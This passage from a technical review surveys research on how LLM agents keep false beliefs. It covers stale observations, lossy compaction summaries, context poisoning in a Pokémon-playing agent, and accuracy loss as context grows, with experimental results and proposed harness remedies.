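The models could drop the false belief even with the old conversation still in context. When the last message included trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 0.368 to 0.929 over all 14 pairs, and the models chose the user's wrong answer only 4.3% of the time. The evidence came from the benchmark's answer key or reference material, so it more or less gave the models the answer. For an agent, a belief like this is a dead end only if the agent can't obtain such evidence or never looks for it.

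The experiment does not separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the models' own replies. By the final question, most of the models had already given the wrong answer themselves, so both were in the context. Merely mentioning the wrong answer beforehand had a smaller effect ($\Delta = 0.17$), and $\Delta$ was still 0.07 when the user mentioned the answer only to say that it was unsupported or incorrect.

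The setting also differs from that of a working agent. The models were small, could only answer by picking a letter, and had no tools to check anything. An agent that doubts a claim about a file can open the file. But an agent's false statements often come with plans and half-finished work that depend on them, which a multiple-choice test leaves out.

### A Pokémon agent looking for tea

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its family of models, describes false beliefs in an agent that played *Pokémon Blue*. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the two versions and spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or give it to the guard, although *Pokémon Blue* contains no such item.

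A false statement could persist in several places in the harness. The harness stored the recent actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals. Once the same mistake was in both the goals and the summaries, clearing the recent actions could not remove it. Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it often took a very long time to undo. In one instance, the agent reasoned that walking into a house and out again might make a guard move.

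A second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns and was supposed to point out such errors. But it read the same context as the agent, and Google lists it among the causes of these fixations. The self-checks in *Reset Is Not Recovery* had the same weakness, since the model that verified the answer still had the misleading conversation in its context.

For a second run, the developer told the model to play as someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google reports that the agent avoided several of the earlier confusions, but that the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. Unlike a verbal reset, the instruction was present from the start, before any false goals had become established.

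The Tea episode was probably not a context dead end in the strict sense. The agent must have passed the guard eventually, since it later reached Victory Road, near the end of the game, and its budget was large enough to continue despite the lost hours. With a tighter limit, the same belief could have ended the run. It is also uncertain whether a fresh context would have helped. A reset would have removed the accumulated goals and summaries that repeated the confusion, but the confusion came from the model's training and appeared at several points in the game, so a new session might have produced it again. Google gives no measurements that would separate the effect of training from that of the accumulated context.

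### When an observation is wrong or out of date

The outdated shipping threshold is easier to study than the Tea, because an experimenter can change a file at a chosen moment. Liu and colleagues built 40 question-answering tasks around a folder of documents. They altered a fact in a document, waited until the agent had read it, and immediately restored the original text. The correct answer was then in the folder, and the false one was in the agent's context. They tested four ways of handling this, along with a control in which they never altered the files:

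| Handling of the outdated reading | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Notice that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Agent must view the change before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Harness corrects or removes the old text | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Control: files never altered | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

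Rereading the file usually corrected these errors, so most of them were not entrenched beliefs. When GLM 5.2 reread a file after getting a notice, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 when it did not reread. The difference is large, but the agent chose whether to reread, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The notice failed mainly because the agent often didn't reread the file after getting it.

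Forcing the agent to view the change is a better test of entrenchment. The agent then had the altered and restored sentences side by side in its context before it could answer, yet GLM 5.2 still got 9 of the 40 tasks wrong. The model answered all 40 correctly when the files had never changed, so the questions were not too hard. The extra steps in this procedure may have caused some of the nine errors, but in others the model could well have kept its old reading despite the evidence.

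Correcting the old text inside the context worked every time. This changes much less than a context reset, because the rest of the history stays. However, the harness must be able to identify which text is false, and here it could detect every change to the files. The correction also doesn't revise any plans or conclusions the agent has already based on the old text.

Agents sometimes overlook an observation even when nothing has changed behind their backs. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an agent in a simulated household that finds a knife on a table and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. They collected 100 cases like this and measured the agent's belief by adding a yes-or-no question to its context, such as whether a key is in a box. If $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers, the measure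 is

$$y\,\big[(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}) - (\ell^{0}_{\text{yes}} - \ell^{0}_{\text{no}})\big],$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the true answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no. The terms marked 0 come from asking the question without any history, which corrects for a general tendency to say yes or no. A positive value means that the belief is correct.

The measure was close to zero before the agent acted. It became strongly negative after the agent wrote its action but before any result arrived, and the true result then raised it only slightly. So the agent formed its false belief by anticipating the outcome of its own action. It is less surprising that the belief survived the result, because Wang and colleagues had selected cases in which the agent ignored the result.

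They then added a description of the true state to the context. The measure turned positive and the agents succeeded more often, although the description may have contained more than the fact the agents had overlooked. As a practical remedy, Wang and colleagues have the agent predict each result, compare the prediction with what it observes and rewrite a short statement of its beliefs. With a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and action, this method raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Small models trained to use the method gained more, up to 31.6 points.

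Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, left the environment entirely unchanged and altered only what the agent saw. Their agent, Qwen3-14B at temperature zero, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through each run, the harness replaced one observation with an older one or with a message that the observation was unavailable. On 75 tasks, this had the following effect:

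| Observation shown to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Correct | 81.3% |
| Unavailable | 72.0% |
| From one action earlier | 68.0% |
| From two actions earlier | 60.0% |

A false observation did more harm than a missing one, perhaps because the agent could at least see from the message that something was missing. The drop from 81.3% to 60.0% is large for a single piece of false text, but it doesn't prove that the agent kept believing the text. The agent may have soon corrected itself and failed because of what it had already done.

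Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of a "refresh", an extra "look" action whose result is appended to the context, by copying each run at the same point and adding a refresh to one copy. In a set of 106 tasks, refreshing after a false observation, taken from two actions earlier, turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. After a correct observation, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. The net gain of seven tasks after a false observation is small enough to be chance, and reporting only that gain would have hidden 27 changed outcomes.

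The rescues did not depend much on the new information. In another set of 67 tasks, refreshing four actions after the false observation rescued ten runs. The same refresh with its result hidden from the agent rescued eight of those ten. If a persistent false belief had been the main problem, seeing the true state should have mattered more. Before the refresh, the agent had already seen the results of four further actions, any of which could have corrected the belief. Xiao and colleagues do not establish why the hidden refresh helped. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan without a new observation raised success by only 1.5 points, so reconsidering alone doesn't explain the effect.

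Because a refresh can make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded, Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to use one. It estimates whether the agent has received a false observation and how likely the run is to succeed with and without a refresh. The program refreshed 16.3% of the runs, which covered the 75 tasks under all four conditions. Success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, because 11 runs that would have failed succeeded, while only 2 that would have succeeded failed. The program never refreshed a run in which the observation was correct.

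## Summaries and notes that lose or distort what the agent knew

An agent with an outdated observation in its context can still compare it with newer ones. Compaction removes much of the material for that comparison by replacing the older history with a summary. The model that writes the summary, called the summariser here, is often the same one that does the task.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, treat compaction as an update that happens again and again during a run. Write $M_{t-1}$ for the previous summary, $H_t$ for the actions and observations since then, and $C$ for the summariser. Leaving out some details, the new summary is

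$$M_t = C(M_{t-1}, H_t), \qquad M_0 = \varnothing.$$

The agent continues from its original instructions, the new summary $M_t$, and usually the last message or two, which the harness keeps word for word. The earlier histories $H_1, \dots, H_{t-1}$ are not inputs to $C$, so they can affect $M_t$ only through the previous summary.

An invented example shows what this can do to a false entry:

1. The agent starts the tests while a package is still installing, and the command times out. The agent writes that the tests may not work here. The summariser shortens this to "Tests cannot run on this machine."
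2. The agent skips the tests, edits two files and checks the edits by reading them. The new summary is "Tests cannot run on this machine. Both edits checked."
3. The agent edits a third file in the same way. The summary becomes "No working tests. Three fixes verified."

In round 1, a careful summariser could have seen from $H_1$ that the installation was unfinished. In round 2, $H_1$ is gone and the summariser has only the false sentence about the installation. An agent can also keep a false belief while the contrary evidence is still in its context, but here it would need new evidence in $H_2$ to correct the mistake. It would have to run the tests to get that evidence, and the sentence makes it less likely to do so. By round 3, the word "verified" also depends on that false sentence, so a working test run would leave a second error to correct.

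Most doubtful entries don't last that long. Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, and counted an entry as unsupported if neither a tool result nor the previous summary established it. Of the unsupported decisions and to-do items, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four of them, because the summariser kept writing new ones. If every entry had a 20.5% chance of surviving each round, fewer than 1% would last three rounds, so an entry that survives its first rewriting seems more likely to survive later ones. However, only longer runs have enough summaries to show this.

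### Omission, distortion and disuse

A summary can omit or distort information the agent needs. The agent may also fail to use a summary that contains the right information.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a web-search example of omission. The agent had three candidate names and had partly verified one of them, Tom. The summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification. The agent investigated those and never returned to Tom, the correct answer.

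Their example of distortion comes from a coding task. The agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave the calls in another. After it finished the first file, the harness compacted the history, and the summary described the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. In another case, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced that name with Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent searched for the wrong man.

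Chen and colleagues call such cases silent deviations. Compaction produces no error message, and every later step starts from the summary, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with the mistake. About 90% of the compaction failures in their workloads were omissions.

Some summaries keep the facts but change how certain they seem. In *CompAct-Bench*, twelve models summarise the same half-finished runs. In one run, the agent was looking for a school with a Latin name that was formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the summary, it had found Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. One model's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted a wrong answer two actions later. In the original run, where the agent had the full history, it kept searching and found the right school.

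The opposite change can also make the agent fail. In another search, the agent had rejected a medical article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three described the article as ruled out and one only listed the mismatch, and the agent succeeded when continuing from each of these four. The other eight left open whether the article might still be the right one. When continuing from five of these, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without an answer. A test that counted retained facts would have scored the twelve summaries about equally.

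Disuse is harder to identify because it looks like omission. In the web searches of CompAct-Bench, 8% of the summaries contained the text of the correct answer. Agents that started from these summaries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 42% for the rest, so 40% still failed with the answer in their summary. One task was to find the name of a yacht, and "Seeker 1" had turned up among spam pages. Three summaries kept the name, but no agent searched for it. Even this case is not pure disuse, because the summaries linked the name to spam and the agent had only three actions left.

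### What compaction costs in CompAct-Bench

CompAct-Bench, published in November 2026, has 200 tasks: 79 web searches, 96 software bugs and 25 office tasks. The benchmark keeps only tasks that its executor, the agent that does the work, had solved three times out of three. The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers take one successful run of each task and cut it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
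2. Each of the twelve models condenses the history before the cut to about a tenth of its length.
3. The executor continues from the environment as it was at the cut, with the task instructions and the summary. It gets only as many actions as the successful run still needed.
4. The researchers repeat the continuation three times for each summary.

Success after compaction averaged 56.7%. The best summariser, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%, and the weakest, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, reached 46.0%.

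The effect of a later cut depended on the kind of task. In web searches, average success fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest. In coding it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A likely reason is that an edit stays in the repository, whereas a search result exists only in the history. The researchers checked this by running the coding tasks with no history and no summary, from either the files at the cut or the original files:

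| Coding success (%) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Files at the cut, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Files at the cut, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

The middle row is a context reset. At the earliest cut, the agent did about as well after a reset as with a summary, but at the later cuts the summary added roughly 14 points. In web searches, where no files preserved the agent's progress, the summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut.

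Runs that started from the saved files scored 18.2, 22.6 and 56.3 points higher than runs that started from the original files. The gap probably grew partly because of the action limit. The runs from the original files seem to have had the same reduced number of actions, and an agent that must redo a whole task in a quarter of the usual steps is unlikely to succeed.

A repository preserves only the progress the agent has written into it. The agent succeeded on 86.9% of the coding tasks in which it had made an edit before the cut, and on 53.0% of the others. For one bug in SymPy, a Python mathematics library, the agent had located a helper function it needed but had not changed any code. Eight summaries included the function's name, and the agent fixed the bug from four of those eight. Four other summaries left it out, and the agent failed with all four after using half of its eight remaining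 actions to find the function again.

To see what the summaries had lost, the researchers used GPT-5.6-Sol to list the information needed to finish each task, an average of 28 items. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. In the failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact. Among agents that stopped early with a wrong answer, 56.7% had a summary that stated an open hypothesis as settled, compared with 46.0% of agents that ran out of actions. GPT-5.6-Sol's labels deserve some caution because it was also one of the twelve summarisers and the researchers checked only a subset of the labels by hand.

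The benchmark probably overstates how much damage the summaries do. In more than 90% of the failures in each kind of task, the agent ran out of actions, and the three screening runs didn't have to be as short as the run that set the limit. Nobody ran continuations with the full history under the same limit, so some of the drop from 100% to 56.7% may be ordinary variation in how many actions the agent takes. The cuts also come much earlier than a harness would normally compact the history, which averaged only 2,300 tokens at the earliest coding cut.

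The choice of starting point matters more for context dead ends. Every run in CompAct-Bench was on its way to success when the researchers cut it, so the benchmark measures only the loss of good context. It doesn't test whether a summary could rescue a stuck agent by dropping a wrong diagnosis.

### Recent events lose their influence

Summaries also hurt agents that can look the facts up again, so missing facts can't explain all of the damage. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) showed this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps and can query their data at any time.

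They took decision points that followed a compaction and gave the model MiniMax-M3 four versions of the context. The versions differed only in how they presented the past, and all ended with the same later steps. The model chose a next action 24 times from each version, without carrying any of them out. If $p(a)$ is the share of choices that fall on action $a$ with the full history and $q(a)$ is the share with another version, the distance between them is

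$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|,$$

which is 0 when the choices match and 1 when they have nothing in common. After a correction for sampling noise, the distances were:

| Context | Distance from full history |
|---|---|
| Old summary, then recent history word for word | 0.149 |
| New summary that includes the recent history | 0.233 |
| Old summary, recent history left out | 0.289 |

Compared with keeping the recent history, leaving it out moved the model's choices by 0.140 and summarising it by 0.084. By this rough measure, the summary lost 60% of the influence that recent events should have had.

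To test whether compaction made the agent's next actions worse or just different, Min and colleagues restored the environment at 590 compaction points and ran up to five actions from the context before compaction and from the context after it. After compaction, the agent's first action led to an error or a refusal about 11 more times per hundred. From the second action on, the agent also repeated noticeably more of its earlier calls.

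Agents with a summary were also worse at recognising that they had finished. At the last decision of a run, under the tightest context limit, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary, compared with 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. Min and colleagues say their experiments do not fully separate the effects of omitted information, distorted accounts of progress and the agent's failure to use what the summary retained.

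Better instructions to the summariser helped a great deal. Min and colleagues had a model rewrite the summarising prompt after comparing summaries that led to more errors with ones that led to fewer. On AppWorld's test tasks, MiniMax-M3's score rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, still short of the 85.7% it reached without compaction. With the same new prompt, Kimi-K2.7-Code's score rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% without compaction. Most of Kimi's loss therefore came from how it wrote its summaries rather than from having a shorter context.

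The choice of summariser also affects the agent's success rate. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on 200 software issues and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent succeeded on 49.0% of issues with the weakest summariser, 50.5% when it wrote its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser. They then trained GLM-4.7-Flash both to write summaries and to do the task, rewarding only success on the task. It reached 56.0%, though part of that gain may come from doing the task better rather than from better summaries.

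### A training run with broken memory

Compaction can also fail outright without stopping the agent. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from training a model to work at a computer's command line. In one training campaign, the harness requested summaries too long to fit the context budget, so 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. After each failure, the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history.

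The agents repeated work they had already completed. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. The campaign kept producing runs and rewards, so nothing in the training loop had visibly broken.

Yang and colleagues warn against blaming longer runs on a faulty reward. A length penalty would have punished the agents for repeating work they had no record of, without fixing the summaries. The model might also have learned habits that make sense only for an agent with no memory. The rise in turns was observed in one campaign, and the account includes no matched campaign with working summaries, so the effect of the broken summaries was not measured.

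### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

Once an agent works from a summary instead of its full history, its behaviour can no longer serve as an independent check on that summary. Slipstream avoids this by letting the agent continue from the full history while the summariser runs in parallel. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches and 3.7 in coding. A judge model then checks whether the summary supports the plan and contains the facts behind those steps. If it does not, the harness has the summary repaired before the agent switches to it.

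Deviations caused by compaction usually become visible within a few steps. In web searches, 97% first appeared in the next step, and in coding 88% did so within three. Success rates rose in all twelve combinations of model, task and compaction threshold, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. In a coding experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, running the summariser in parallel without the judge gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from the judge's check.

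The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the coding summaries, but each run contains several compactions, so the repairs could affect enough runs to explain the gain in success of up to 8.8 points. At a rejection rate of 7%, a run with five compactions has about a 30% chance of at least one repair.

Slipstream's check would do little for an agent that is already stuck, because it preserves whatever the agent was going to do anyway. If the agent is repeating a failed edit, its next few steps will be more failed edits, and the judge will look for a summary that supports them.

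Min and Chen check where each entry in a summary came from. They collected the summarising prompts of 29 agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. The summaries therefore mix what the environment reported with what the summariser inferred, and the agent can't tell the two apart. In OpenClaw's summaries, 67.7% of the open to-do items were unsupported, compared with 3.4% of the entries for exact identifiers.

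The inferred entries can do harm. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 runs, that action carried out a specific summary entry. No tool result supported 22 of these entries, and tool results contradicted another three. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for.

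Their remedy, source-judged compaction, works on each new summary before the agent sees it:

1. A program splits the summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the recent tool results.
2. Jev, the decision model from the LoopRoute experiments, estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool result or from the previous summary.
3. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

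The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench consists of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
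| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

On AppWorld, pruning recovered between two fifths and two thirds of the loss from compaction. The smallest gain, on OfficeBench with MiniMax-M3, was two tasks out of 95, and average success there fell by one point.

Pruning unsupported entries seems to help because the agent goes back to the original instructions, which stay in its context. It does not work by removing falsehoods, since unsupported entries were correct 90.6% of the time, barely less often than supported ones (92.2%). In one case, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". A summary entry recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line in two of its three runs. When that entry was removed, the agent read the request itself and changed the answer for meditation to "no" in all three runs.

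The method can also delete useful entries. In one task it removed a correct reminder to text only newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs. The method would probably also miss the false entry about the tests in the invented example, because that entry is based on a real timeout message in round 1, and from round 2 on, the previous summary counts as its source.

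### When the error is in a notes file

Clearing the context deletes a faulty summary but leaves the notes file in the workspace. If the agent in the invented example has copied its false entry about the tests into its notes, the entry will still be there after a reset, and the agent can look too weak for the task, as described earlier.

How weak the agent looks depends on how often it checks the note in a new session. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a clean context succeeded two thirds of the time. If the agent can now succeed only if it first checks the note, and it checks with probability $q$, its fresh-context value is $\tfrac{2}{3}q$, or about 0.07 when $q = 0.1$. Repeated resets would eventually help if the agent were equally likely to check in every session. But an agent that trusts the note may also add to it, for example by recording that the tests are still unavailable,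 and in the next session it then has two entries to doubt instead of one.

A researcher can detect this by adding a third condition to the usual comparison between continuing the run and resetting the context. In the third condition, the researcher resets the context and deletes the suspect note, but leaves all other files alone. If the agent succeeds only in the third condition, the note caused the failure in the other two. Deleting the whole notes file is a worse test because it also removes any true and useful information.

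In *SWE-Residual*, inherited code misled agents with fresh contexts in a similar way. A false note could mislead an agent more than inherited code does, because its conclusion is explicit, or less, because one sentence is easier to check than a repository.

Source-judged compaction offers little protection against false notes. When the agent opens its notes with a tool, the text comes back as a tool result, which the judge accepts as a source, so reading a false note can give it a source. It would be safer for the agent to record the evidence along with the conclusion. If the note says "The tests timed out while packages were still installing" instead of "Tests cannot run on this machine", the next session has a reason to try again.

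## Falling accuracy as the context grows

In the cases so far, something specific in the context misled the agent, such as a false statement or a faulty summary. Accuracy can also fall when every line of the context is true. Length alone lowers accuracy somewhat, even when the extra text is blank. Content can lower it further, especially when it includes the agent's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, the length of the context and the number of mistakes in it usually grow together, so separating their effects requires an experiment.

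### How relevant text loses influence

For each new token, an attention head gives every earlier token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The weights always add up to 1. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out, they are a fixed budget that more positions must share as the text grows. Suppose one token carries the fact the model needs, and its score is higher by $\Delta$ than those of $n$ other tokens. Its weight is then

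$$\frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With $\Delta = 8$, the token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 3% among 100,000. It still has the highest score among the 100,000, but it contributes very little to the head's output.

Text that resembles the needed fact distracts a model much more than unrelated text does. In measurements from *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a token from a similar-looking passage added about 340 times as much to the sum in the denominator as a token from an easily dismissed one. If a tenth of the distracting text is similar, it accounts for about 97% of what all the distracting text adds to that sum. An agent's history is likely to contain a lot of similar text, such as several older versions of the same file.

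### Length with the evidence held fixed

A model's accuracy can fall as its context grows even when it can still retrieve the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question in short problems, and separately tested whether the model could recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

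Du and colleagues then used blank space as a less distracting filler. It still lowered the accuracy of both small open models they tested, even when the evidence was right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that it received no attention. Llama's accuracy at adding three variables still fell from 97% to 47%. Dilution can't explain this drop, because masked tokens take up none of the model's attention. The masked filler only put more distance between the evidence and the question, and they suggest that training leaves models worse at handling some positions than others.

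Most commercial models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice questions and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, but a Claude model lost 67.6.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, ran a similar test on newer reasoning models. They placed long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems:

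| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy after filler (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

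Accuracy fell only modestly, but every model reasoned less. To find out why, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from another model, Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler in front of the same reasoning. With the filler, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. The filler made the model stop checking sooner, which in an agent would mean fewer chances to notice a false belief or a failed step.

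How much length matters also depends on the question. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, the standard long-context test. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well at 128,000 tokens until the questions became harder. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models and found that most models' scores fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some scores dropped abruptly; Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, lost 12.0 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

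Long runs also require more dependent steps, and the resulting drop in accuracy can look like an effect of context length. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents repair web apps, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1% as the chain of dependent repairs grew from depth 1 to depth 8. The score fell even among runs with similar context lengths. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) first attributed nearly all of a decline in accuracy to context length, because longer proofs came with longer contexts. Varying proof length and context length separately showed that both lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

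### Past errors that lead to new ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning to test the effect of past mistakes. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

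The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. When they had to do both and keep a running total without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

Turn accuracy measures only the latest update. If a model writes 60 instead of 57 and then correctly adds −64 to get −4, the later turn counts as correct. So if turn accuracy falls, the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

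Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must have come from length. Accuracy did drop in smaller models, but it stayed close to perfect in very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the very large models. Length can't explain this second decline, because the number of turns was the same in every version.

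They call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to write the most likely continuation of its context, and to another wrong answer being more likely after many wrong ones. Unlike a repetition loop, self-conditioning does not require the model to copy any particular mistake.

Earlier errors had little effect on thinking models. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of wrong answers. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

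Limiting the context to the most recent turns also improved the performance of Gemma3 12B, a model without thinking, and the improvement grew as the window shrank. A short window suits this task because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the next word.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite on three similar tasks, using mostly older models. Shortening the history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, drives the decline. But shortening a history can also delete information the model was using, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

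### Where thinking models are still affected

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. The drop was smaller for GPT-5 (87.5% to 81.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (94.2% to 90.4%). In further tests on open models, telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the loss on most tasks.

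The two findings are compatible. A thinking model can recompute a running total from the words and the dictionary without using its old answers, but it has to read a wrong solution to check it. A working agent is closer to the second case, because it has to read its history to know what it has already done.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, and they include some failures that this report would call repetition loops.

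Their main experiment has no environment, so correcting the history removes the error completely. An agent's mistake may also be stored in a file or a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took agents that had stored a wrong value and edited only their histories, leaving the wrong value in place. When the edited history showed the agent entering the right value, its accuracy on upcoming entries fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

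### A counter that breaks while the sums stay right

An average error rate may not show which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking off. Each message contained a code, two numbers and a random token. The model normally replied with the number of records so far, the code, the sum of the two numbers and the token. Computing the sum requires only the current message, which Serval calls local processing, while the record count continues from the model's previous reply.

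In 20 undisturbed runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, the counter failed in all 20 runs and was wrong in 63% of the replies. The error rate for local processing was 0.58% with the block and 0.77% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A repeat on another machine gave the same pattern, although its results do not rule out a rise in local errors of up to 62%.

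Length is unlikely to have caused the counter errors. At step 100, the block raised the typical prompt from about 5,860 tokens to 6,670, and prompts in the undisturbed runs later grew well past that size without a counter error. Even a relevant addition, a list of codes already seen, broke the counter in all 20 runs, although it helped the model recognise repeated codes.

In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each new count was correct given the one before, so the original error persisted without the new errors that self-conditioning produces. When every later message stated the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

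A single reminder was less reliable while the irrelevant blocks continued. Of the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge, only 4 stayed correct to the end. A harness can easily count records and repeat the number, but it can't repeat a fact it doesn't have. The results also come from one small model on an artificial task.

### When a gradual decline becomes a dead end

Small error rates compound. If a task needs $t$ steps, each correct with independent probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is $p^t$. For 100 steps,

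$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right with a fresh context and 95% with a long one. These numbers are invented, but they show what the verdict depends on:

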